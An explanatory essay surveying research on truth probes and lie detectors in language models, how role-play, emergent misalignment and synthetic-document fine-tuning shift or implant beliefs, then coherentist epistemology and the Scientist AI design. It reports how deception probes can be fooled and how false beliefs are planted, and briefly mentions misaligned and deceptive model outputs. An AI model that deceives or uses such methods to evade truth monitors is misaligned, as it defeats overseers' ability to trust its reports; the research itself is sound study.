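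Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied characters with false beliefs of this kind. The characters were ten historical figures, including Darwin, Herodotus and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but would probably have been accepted by the character, and 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which are also false but would have been rejected. One era-believed statement for Darwin is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A probe that tracks truth should score both sets alike, while a probe that tracks the character's beliefs should score the era-believed statements as more true.

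The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with replications on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. Sturgeon and colleagues changed the models in five ways:

- **System prompt:** a description of the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- **Biographical facts:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name.
- **Persona fine-tuning:** training on 300 answers written in character.
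- **Character training:** the researchers write a short constitution for the character, train the model to prefer answers that follow it, and then train it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here bad medical advice, which makes a model misbehave much more broadly. This involves no historical character and serves as a comparison.

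When asked about personal details such as their name and birthplace, the Llama models answered in character every time with a system prompt, 98 percent of the time after persona fine-tuning, and about half the time with 32 biographical facts.

Raw probe scores differ between models, so the researchers put them on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − μ_F) / (μ_T − μ_F)

Here s is a statement's raw score, and μ_F and μ_T are the average scores of known false and known true statements. If these averages are −2 and 3, a statement with a raw score of −1 gets 0.2, a fifth of the way from the false average to the true one. The lift is how much the average calibrated score of a set of falsehoods rises after training. Because training can rotate the truth direction, the researchers fitted a new probe to each retrained model.

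They also ran two tests of behaviour. In the first, they wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the model defended the claim. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from the claim. The table gives the results for Llama, with the lift on Qwen for comparison.

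| Training | Lift, Llama | Lift, Qwen | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 0.089 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model spoke fluently as Darwin, but its internal score for Darwin's errors barely changed. It usually gave up those errors when challenged, often while staying in character. It defended 65 percent of the statements that were true both in the character's time and today, so pressure alone doesn't explain why it gave up the errors.

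The three rows aren't strictly comparable. The lift for emergent misalignment covers falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while its behavioural rates cover 390 statements in 13 categories, some of them harmless. The paper also describes character training's 0.124 as a lift in one place and as a gap over era-false statements in another. That figure comes from layer 30 of Llama, where the researchers themselves found that a probe trained on plain text fell to chance on text in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe did work on chat text, the gap was 0.201 after character training, compared with close to zero for persona fine-tuning. The conclusion that character training goes deeper therefore doesn't depend on the weaker layer 30 measurement.

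After character training, the model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The new probes gave lower scores to truths that people in the character's era rejected, but the original probe's scores didn't confirm this.

### What the protection gap measures

Although light role-play barely raised the scores of era-believed falsehoods, it did set them apart from other falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues measure this with what they call the protection gap:

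protection gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false)

Here Δ is the change in average score after the model takes on the character. The gap can be positive even when every score falls. At layer 30 of Llama, a character prompt lowered the average score of era-believed statements by 0.91 and that of era-false statements by 1.88 on the probe's raw scale, which gives a gap of 0.97. The prompt also lowered the average score of statements that are true today and were accepted at the time, by 1.61.

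At layer 56, the gap was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for a system prompt, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for 32 biographical facts. These are raw scores, so they can't be compared with the lifts above. Persona fine-tuning also has a larger gap than character training, although character training ranks higher by both lift and behaviour. The gap detects some influence of the character on the truth signal, but it is a poor measure of how deeply a model holds a belief.

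Some of the gap may not come from the particular character. When the researchers gave Llama biographical facts about the other characters, the gap was 0.67, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right character. Neutral encyclopedia facts produced a gap of about 0.35. On Qwen, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, not whether the model believes it. Their results give some reason for this worry. Llama's average score for falsehoods believed in the persona's era was already about 0.38 before persona fine-tuning, more than a third of the way from false to true, and rose only to 0.43 afterward. Superseded theories sound plausible and appear in many old books, so a probe that tracked likelihood would also give them middling scores.

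Other evidence suggests that the probe isn't just predicting what the character would say. The researchers trained a different probe to separate statements that people of the character's era believed from those they thought false, and it was 95 percent accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). So the model represents "accepted in that era" separately from "true". This rules out the character's opinion as an explanation for the truth probe's results, but it doesn't rule out likelihood.

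Probe scores were also weakly linked to behaviour. The persona fine-tuned models defended statements about 7 percent of the time when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27 percent of the time when it was one above. In the misaligned models, probe scores and behaviour often diverged. These models also defended harmless falsehoods, even though the probe scores for these had barely changed. This looks more like general stubbornness than new beliefs.

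The researchers suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's picture of the world. Their evidence is that emergent misalignment turned the truth direction much further from the original (cosine 0.58) than persona fine-tuning did (0.82 or 0.97, depending on the analysis). But character training turned it further still (0.40) and produced a smaller lift, so how far the direction turns can't be the whole explanation.

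### Lie detectors that track obedience

If a prompted character leaves the truth signal mostly intact, a good lie detector should be able to find that signal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on answers that three models gave while playing 15 characters who reject basic facts. The characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The prompts described the character, as in "You are a staunch flat-earther", but didn't dictate the answers.

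A flat-earther who denies that the earth is round is being sincere, so calling these answers lies requires a definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says when it answers as its default assistant and has no incentive to deceive. They kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly.

Their data set pairs each false answer given in character with a true answer from the default assistant. Six of the eight probes separated the two fairly well on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore ran a second test with both answers placed after the character prompt.

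They also built three further tests, each of which sets truth against something that usually goes with it:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, so another wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but it doesn't tell the model to express it.
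- **Compliance:** the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". The true answer breaks the instruction and the false one follows it.

The table gives the AUROC on Llama for some of the probes, which are named after what their original developers trained them on. An AUROC near 0 means that a probe consistently ranks false answers above true ones.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
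|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
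| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the probes scored below chance when both answers followed the same prompt. On the compliance test, all but one of the existing probes scored below chance, and the exception gave inverted scores on other tests. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether an answer follows the model's instructions. That is a good proxy for truth if the assistant was trained to be honest, but a very bad one if it has been told to be a flat-earther.

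The probe in the first row is especially relevant to consistency because its training data included every statement in both affirmative and negated form, so it couldn't succeed by treating the word "not" as a sign of falsehood. About 90 percent of the time, it still ranked the false answer that followed the instruction above the true answer that didn't. Whether an answer follows an instruction has nothing to do with negation, so adding negations to the training data doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe tracks instruction-following rather than truth.

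The new probe is trained on the same kinds of statement, plus examples in which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer and a label records which answer is correct. In these examples the true answer is improbable and disobeys the prompt, so neither likelihood nor compliance can substitute for truth. The probe's perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed its training data with those alternatives in mind. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because its training covered only cities, translations and chemical symbols. These results came from using known facts to break the link between truth and a specific alternative.

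Probes may also track properties other than truth that nobody has thought to test for. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, so something those tests don't cover must have caused the failure. The study used only single questions and prompted characters, so it doesn't show how the new probe would do on a model with character training.

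Von Klinski and colleagues criticise the historical-persona study for placing its statements in the user's turn, which leaves it unclear whether the model would make them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they put the statements in the model's turn. The two studies mostly agree that when Llama was prompted to play a character, it kept enough of the distinction between true and false for a well-trained probe to recover it.

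Personas can also be used to build a deception detector. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, averaged a model's activations while it played deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They found the main directions along which these averages differ and trained deception probes on those directions alone. On two small Llama models, these probes usually generalized to new data sets better than probes trained on the full activations. However, they detect a deceptive manner, which is absent when a persona sincerely believes something false, such as that the earth is flat.

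### When the conversation moves the truth direction

A probe's score for a sentence also depends on the text before it, and often it should. For example, "the beam is cracked" should score as less likely to be true after a report that an inspection found no cracks. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and two colleagues compared how three kinds of probe scored sentences in different contexts on four language models. The models took supporting and contradicting context into account, but context irrelevant to a sentence's truth also had a sizeable effect on its score.

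When the researchers edited the model's activations to move a premise along the truth direction, related hypotheses moved along it too. This suggests that the model uses the direction in its reasoning. It also means that a false premise can shift related claims. If the model places "no beam is cracked" towards the true end because the prompt states it, the claims that depend on it will tend to shift the same way, and the probe will rate a coherent set of falsehoods as true.

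Longer conversations may move the signal further. Von Klinski and colleagues cite Lampinen and others (2026), who showed that representations of truth can drift very far over a conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) cites an experiment by Sarkar and colleagues in which two language models work together on a task. One model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition is true. Such a shift isn't always a mistake, because an assertion is often good evidence, but it means that a truth probe read mid-conversation may partly reflect who has said what.

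Tran tested whether a probe follows truth or the answer a model is sticking to. He fitted a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied the same probe again after the user had replied. If the probe measured truth, its score should rise only when a wrong answer becomes right. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score also rose on 79 of 80 questions when the user just asked again and the model repeated its error.

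This is weak evidence about models in general. Results on Llama-3-8B supported the finding after Tran trimmed the model's answers, but on four other models it didn't hold for questions that the probe hadn't seen. The behavioural results were clearer. Asking again almost never corrected an error, while a message that contained the correct answer corrected 75 to 95 percent of persistent errors on Qwen2.5-7B. Plausible wrong answers also led models to give up correct ones. The effect depended on the user naming an answer, whether or not it was true.

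### Beliefs implanted by training

Besides giving a model a character to play, researchers can give it false information about the world. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights that store a fact, and synthetic document fine-tuning. In the last method, a language model writes tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim is true, and the researchers train the target model on them. The documents explain the claim, support it and draw out its consequences, so the model learns a coherent story around the false fact.

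The researchers measured how deeply each model believed a false fact by checking whether it used the fact in related tasks, whether it stuck to it when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. One such fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. The related tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The researchers challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against it for four turns.

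As in light role-play, models given the system prompt used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure, and their activations still distinguished these facts from real knowledge. Direct edits performed badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without fitting it into a coherent whole. Models trained on documents usually kept their false beliefs when challenged, and their activations for these beliefs resembled those for real knowledge, so a truth probe on such a model labels the implanted belief as true.

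The method was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model's activations also differed between such claims and real knowledge. Its existing knowledge partly counteracted the false belief, which suggests that implanted beliefs are most secure where the model knows little that contradicts them.

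Training can also make a model more likely to act as if it believes false facts in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 invented facts, with each document's fact in a tag at the start of the prompt. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

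The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared well above their normal level when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. So whether a false sentence in a prompt leaves a visible sign of falsehood inside a model can depend on how the model was trained.

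There are reasons to doubt that the model fully believes its false facts. It gave them up under push-back more readily than a model trained on documents about one fact. Its activations may also represent the facts as false in a form that a list of words misses. In a further training stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. This raised its scores, but they warn that training against one of their own measures makes that measure harder to trust.

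Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide the clearest test of whether a truth direction follows the facts or the training, in *Social Priors*. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 documents. The sets described the same situations but gave different accounts of most people's main motive for using AI assistants: to help others, to exploit others, to pursue their own legitimate goals, or just to complete a task. At most one of these accounts can be true.

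The researchers fitted a truth direction to the original model, using statements about cities and translations along with their negations, and applied it unchanged to the four copies. In each copy's activations, the claims of its own world lay closer to the true end of this direction than the claims of the other three worlds. The probe was fitted to the original model on unrelated subjects, so this wasn't because the copies had adapted to it.

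Kumar and colleagues negated the claims to test whether the direction responded only to familiar phrases, since such a direction would still give a high score to a familiar claim with a "not" in it. The preference for each copy's own world survived. The truth direction also worked on ordinary facts, so all four copies passed a negation check while favouring accounts of the world that contradict one another.

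## When agreement among witnesses is evidence of truth

Models trained on different fictional worlds can each hold a consistent view while contradicting one another. Philosophers have discussed this problem for more than a century in debates about coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. In these debates, "coherent" claims must agree with or support one another, which requires more than obeying the axioms of probability. Some philosophers go further and define truth itself as coherence, so that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with "some specified set of propositions" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Coherence Theory of Truth*).

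### Many coherent stories

Russell, in *What Is Truth?*, objected that many different sets of beliefs could each be coherent. A novelist might invent a past for the world that fits everything we know but differs from the real one. Russell's best-known example is the false statement "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder," about the Victorian historian William Stubbs. The statement belongs to some coherent story, but Russell (1959) wrote in *My Philosophical Development* that nobody can believe it is part of the whole of truth. To exclude it, we already need a sense of "true" that doesn't depend on coherence.

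Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, reply that none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the view Russell attacked. A defender of the theory could also say that a true claim must cohere with what people actually believe, which excludes the claim that Stubbs was hanged. But then a widespread misconception could count as true.

The same objection applies to coherence as a justification for beliefs. Most coherentists answer it by giving some claims special status from the outset, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. For the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, these were "supposed facts asserted", such as the reports of witnesses or of one's own memory. For Laurence BonJour, they were beliefs that arise spontaneously. A novelist's invented past is not based on such reports. The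 question is then whether agreement between reports that people have actually made is evidence that the reports are true.

### Lewis's unreliable witnesses

In 1946 Lewis argued that individually unreliable witnesses can establish a story if they tell it independently. A false witness could tell any of many stories, so two false witnesses are unlikely to choose the same one.

Suppose that one of ten people committed a theft, and each is equally likely to be guilty. Every witness names the culprit with probability 0.3 and otherwise names one of the nine innocent people at random. The probability of naming a particular innocent person is therefore 0.7/9, or about 0.078. If one witness names Steve, the probability that he is guilty is:

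(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.078) = 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3

If a second witness independently names him too, it becomes:

(0.1 × 0.3²) / (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.078²) = 0.0090 / 0.0144 = 0.62

A third such witness raises the probability to 0.86 and a fourth to 0.96, although each of them is wrong more often than right.

Suppose the second witness just repeats what the first one said. If the first names Steve, the second will too, whether or not Steve is guilty. The second report multiplies both terms in the first calculation by 1, so the probability stays at 0.3. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise answers independently, the probability rises only to 0.34.

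The calculation requires conditional independence. Write A for the claim, and E₁ and E₂ for the facts that the first and second witnesses assert it. Once we know whether A is true, learning that one witness asserted it must not change the probability that the other did:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

Witnesses can violate this condition without ever speaking to each other. Suppose that all the mistaken witnesses share one misconception and name the same innocent person, but we don't know who that person is. A single report still has a 0.3 probability of being right. Two witnesses are both right in 9 percent of cases and both wrong in 49 percent, and now they agree whenever both are wrong. If they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.09/0.58, or about 0.16, so the second report makes the first less credible.

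People who write training text copy one another and share misconceptions, so the number who agree is a poor guide to how much evidence there is. Krestnikov's results with small language models fit this account. Correct solutions had an advantage over random errors but essentially none over a single coherent false rule.

### Can agreement create credibility from nothing?

Lewis thought that each report must have some credibility of its own. BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement between independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only explanation, even if their reports had no credibility to begin with. The dispute can be settled by writing the probabilities as odds. With conditional independence, the odds after two reports are:

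P(A)/P(not A) × P(E₁ | A)/P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | A)/P(E₂ | not A)

If a single report doesn't change the probability of A, the witness is equally likely to assert A whether it is true or false. The last two fractions are then both 1, so the odds don't change. In the theft example, this happens when a witness is right with probability 0.1, the same as guessing. Even if a hundred such witnesses named Steve, the probability of his guilt would still be 0.1. If each witness is right with probability only 0.05, two reports naming Steve reduce the probability of his guilt to about 0.02. Under these conditions, agreement can raise the probability of A only if individual reports already do. Michael Huemer published an argument of this kind in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002.

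One reply is that BonJour meant something else by a lack of credibility. Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, considers witnesses to a crime with ten suspects, where we have as much reason to think the witnesses are liars as truthful. On this reading, a report without credibility gives its claim a probability of 0.5. With ten suspects, such a report raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, which is strong evidence. If errors are spread evenly over the other suspects, two independent reports that agree raise it to 0.9. Roche's reading makes BonJour's claim correct, but the witnesses are then credible in Lewis's sense.

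Huemer later rejected his own refutation and proposed weaker conditions. He replaced conditional independence with the requirement that, after the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to do so if A is true than if it is false. He also required only that a report has no effect when the other witness fails to confirm it:

P(A | E₁, not E₂) = P(A)

Under these conditions, agreement can raise the probability of A, but only if the first report is already evidence by itself. P(A | E₁) is a weighted average of the probability of A when the second witness agrees and the probability when they don't. If the probability is above P(A) when they agree and equal to P(A) when they don't, the average must also be above P(A).

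A more radical option is to give up conditional independence while keeping each report worthless on its own. Suppose claim A has a prior probability of 0.5 and each witness asserts it 40 percent of the time, whether or not it is true. Both assert it together in 30 percent of cases if it is true, but in only 10 percent if it is false. One report leaves the probability at 0.5, while agreement raises it to 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis's own, looser notion of independence allows such cases. Coherence can then provide evidence that no single report contains, but there must be some reason why the reports coincide more often when they are true. Similarly, GPT-5's honest mathematical solutions stood out from the deceptive ones only when the judge model scored several together.

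### Measuring how coherent a set of reports is

Lewis's witnesses agree completely, but most reports only partly fit together. Coherentists would like a measure of fit for which more coherence means a higher probability of truth. Two simple candidates for a pair of claims are:

- **Overlap:** P(both are true) / P(at least one is true)
- **Shogenji's ratio:** P(both are true) / [P(first is true) × P(second is true)]

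The table applies them to reports in the style of Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, again with ten equally likely suspects.

| First report | Second report | Overlap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve | Steve | 1 | 10 |
| Steve, Martin or David | Steve, Martin or David | 1 | 3.3 |
| Steve, Martin or David | Steve, John or James | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Overlap measures how far the reports agree, and the ratio measures how striking their agreement is.

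Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in the 1990s that a set of claims can become more coherent without becoming more probable. Suppose Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. If Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin, the story fits together better, but three claims can't be more probable together than two of them. Luc Bovens and Olsson answered that we have to calculate the probability given that Rick made his report. They gave an example in which adding a report made a set of claims both more coherent and more probable.

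A less coherent set of reports could be more probable just because its witnesses are better, so the usual test compares sets from independent witnesses who are somewhat credible and equally reliable. Two theorems show that even under these conditions, the more coherent set is not always more probable.

### The impossibility results

Olsson considers two witnesses who assert the same claim, which has prior probability h. Each witness is fully reliable with probability r. Otherwise the witness pays no attention to the facts and asserts the claim with probability h. When both assert it, its probability becomes:

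[h + r(1 − h)]² / [h + r²(1 − h)]

For "Steve did it", h is 0.1, and for "Steve, Martin or David did it", h is 0.3. The formula gives:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Both say "Steve" | Both say "Steve, Martin or David" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 37% |
| 50% | 93% | 89% |

Witnesses who ignore the facts rarely settle on a claim as specific as "Steve", so agreement on it is good evidence that they are reliable, provided this was reasonably likely to begin with. When witnesses are almost certainly unreliable, the claim's low prior probability matters more. A measure that ranks the "Steve" reports as more coherent is therefore wrong in the first row, and one that ranks them as less coherent is wrong in the second. Olsson proves that every measure that depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses say has this problem, unless it gives the same value to all cases of two witnesses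 making the same claim. Overlap always gives such cases a value of 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it also can't show which of them is more probable.

One could object that the two claims in this example have different prior probabilities, so other things aren't equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, restate a result from their 2003 book that avoids this objection. They assume that each report depends only on whether its own claim is true, and that all witnesses have the same reliability r. Here r is 1 minus the probability of a report if its claim is false, divided by the probability if it is true. At r = 0.9, for example, a witness is a tenth as likely to assert a false claim as a true one. If aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the n claims are false, the probability that all are true, given the reports, is:

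a₀ / [a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + … + aₙ(1 − r)ⁿ]

They compare two sets of three claims, each with a prior probability of 0.05 that all three are true:

| Set | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, r = 0.5 | All true, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 17% | 61% |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 15% | 65% |

When witnesses are reliable, the main risk is that one is wrong, which is more likely in the first set. Less reliable witnesses could easily make two errors, so the second set's 0.70 counts heavily against it. Which set is more probable depends on the witnesses' reliability, so any measure that ranks one set above the other gives the wrong order at one of these two levels. The overlap measure also has this problem, since it gives the first set 0.11 and the second 0.05, but the second is more probable at r = 0.9.

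Bovens and Hartmann conclude that four assumptions can't all hold:

- Coherence applies to whole sets of reports.
- It depends only on probabilities.
- Any two sets can be ranked by it.
- More coherence means more probability, other things being equal.

They would give up the third, arguing that there may sometimes be no sensible answer to which of two sets is more coherent. Olsson replies that their example doesn't force this conclusion, because a measure could also give the two sets equal values.

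Both theorems are consistent with Lewis's calculation, in which two independent witnesses raise the probability to 0.62. The theorems show that the probability of a set of reports depends on the people who made them as well as on their contents. Some philosophers accept this and defend coherence as a rule of thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. Others, including Huemer, reject the independence assumption or want more factors held equal. The second approach can become trivial, because almost any measure succeeds if enough factors are held equal.

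Paul Thagard measures coherence by how well claims explain one another, without using probabilities. Ted Poston argues that the result against BonJour doesn't carry over to such theories, while Olsson expects Thagard's theory to have the same difficulty as the probabilistic ones. Thagard treats the results of observation as somewhat acceptable on their own, so he doesn't rely on coherence alone.

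### Computing the most coherent set

Coherence-driven inference turns Thagard's approach into a calculation. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, use a language model to judge which pairs of claims fit together. Each pair u and v gets a weight A(u, v), which is positive if the claims are consistent, negative if they are inconsistent and zero if they are unrelated. An algorithm then divides the claims into accepted and rejected ones so as to maximize

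coherence = −Σ A(u, v)

where the sum covers only pairs with one claim on each side. Suppose that claims a and b fit together (weight 1) and both conflict with c (weight −1 each). Accepting a and b and rejecting c gives a score of 2. Accepting a and c and rejecting b gives 0.

The score doesn't change if the two sides swap places, so accepting only c also scores 2. Contrast-consistent search had the same problem, since its loss couldn't determine which end of the scale meant "true". Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, resolves it with an established fact. He took six claims about ending the war in Ukraine from the White House meeting between Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy in February 2025. The best division, which scored 1.5, put three claims in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire on one side and three claims about Russia's conduct on the other.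 One of the claims about Russia was that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless because Russia has a history of breaking agreements. Huntsman accepted the second side because it contained a claim he regarded as established, that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and consistently broken agreements. That claim already contains the main premise of the conclusion about ceasefires, so coherence contributed little to it.

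An example about Dutch cities in Huntsman and Thomas shows how much can depend on the choice of anchors. One of the highest-scoring sets accepts that The Hague is the capital of the Netherlands, that parliament is there and that the prime minister lives there. These claims fit together well, but the capital is Amsterdam. Fixing that fact isn't enough, because the highest-scoring divisions are then ones with the accepted and rejected sides swapped, and they all place parliament in Amsterdam too. A second anchor, that parliament is in The Hague, excludes them. The set with the right capital and seat of parliament had only a near-optimal score before any facts were fixed.

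Huntsman and Thomas suggest fixing established claims in advance as hard constraints, much as researchers fixed trusted facts for the solvers that repaired models' answers. Building the graph from text can also introduce errors. On artificial sets of 5 to 23 claims, the best models they tested, all from 2024, scored about 0.9 out of 1 when few claims were related, but only about 0.6 to 0.7 when most were. The basic method also compares claims only in pairs, so it can miss a contradiction that appears only when three claims are considered together, like the majority's in the bridge example.

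Olsson's criticism of Thagard also applies to the graph. Olsson argues that coherence bears on truth only when it holds between the contents of actual reports, whereas Thagard's theory lets any propositions cohere. The graph records claims but not who made them. It therefore represents a claim that ten people checked independently the same way as one that nine people copied from a tenth, and it provides no way to learn which sources to trust.

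## The truth variable in the Scientist AI proposal

Unlike a coherence graph, the proposed Scientist AI would treat who said what as data and infer from it which claims are true. The proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and colleagues set out the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want a system that gives honest probabilities and has no goals of its own. Much of the paper argues that such a system would be safe, but it also argues that the system would learn a variable for truth that differs from what people say.

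### How the design separates claims from assertions

The first stage would turn every piece of training text into statements that are definitely true or false. "Hello!" is neither, so it would become "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record:

- **Communication act:** a named source said or wrote something, with the place and date.
- **Factual observation:** a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement.

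In the Scientist AI proposal, text counts as a communication act unless there is a specific reason to treat it as a factual observation. The proposal's example is the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions, which stated in 2025 that the earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. It is true that the society stated this. Whether the earth accelerates upward is a separate variable that nobody observes directly. The claim should get a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

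In the second stage, LawZero would train a predictor Q to estimate the probability of any statement y given any other statement x. The target is the posterior, which is the probability of y once a prior P₀ has been updated on the n records in the dataset Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The prior covers causal models of the world, and Bengio and colleagues suggest giving more weight to models with short descriptions. They require a training loss that is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every query.

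A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could explain a query. Whenever a record reports that somebody asserted x, the Explainer must propose "x is true", and the predictor then estimates how probable that is. Outside mathematics and measurement, nearly all records are communication acts, so the predictor would get little training in estimating whether claims are true without this rule. The rule also means that a mistake in predicting who says what changes the probability the predictor assigns to the underlying claim.

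The predictor can answer a query directly, or it can average over the possible explanations z:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

For a coherent predictor, the two answers are the same. The loss would penalize a predictor whose stated explanations don't support its conclusion, because the probabilities it assigns to the explanations and the conclusion would be inconsistent.

### One contested claim through the pipeline

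Suppose the training data contain three documents about the claim "the bridge is unsafe". The table shows how the first stage would record each document, with invented probabilities of that record if the bridge is unsafe and if it is safe.

| Record | Kind | If unsafe | If safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector wrote on 3 March that the bridge is unsafe | communication act | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The council stated on 10 March that the bridge is safe | communication act | 0.6 | 0.9 |
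| A gauge showed high strain under a test load on 12 March | factual observation | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If 20 percent of similar bridges are unsafe, the posterior probability is:

(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.0576 / 0.0720 = 0.80

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the records are independent once we know whether the bridge is safe, the same condition Lewis's witnesses had to meet.

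The predictor should now give different answers to questions that sound alike. It should give a probability of 1 to "the inspector wrote that the bridge is unsafe" and to "the council stated that the bridge is safe", because both are known to have happened. It should give 0.80 to "the bridge is unsafe" and 0.20 to "the bridge is safe". The probability that a second, equally reliable inspector would write that the bridge is unsafe is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. A system that predicted only what people write would answer 0.66 even when asked whether the bridge is unsafe.

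In the real system, the predictor would have to learn from other records how often inspectors and councils are right, because nobody would supply these numbers. This is why each communication act includes its source and date. If the predictor learned that this council calls bridges safe 90 percent of the time, whatever their condition, the council's statement would give no information about the bridge, and the probability that the bridge is unsafe would rise to 0.86.

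### The argument for a separate truth variable

Bengio and colleagues give three reasons why a model that explains its data well should contain variables for facts.

The first is causal. The state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, and their beliefs cause their statements. A causal model that includes the crack in the beam can therefore predict the reports better than one in which the reports have no cause.

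They also argue that factual variables save space. A single fact about a chemical compound's properties can explain both laboratory measurements and what many authors write about the compound in different languages and decades. A model without that fact would need a separate explanation for each context.

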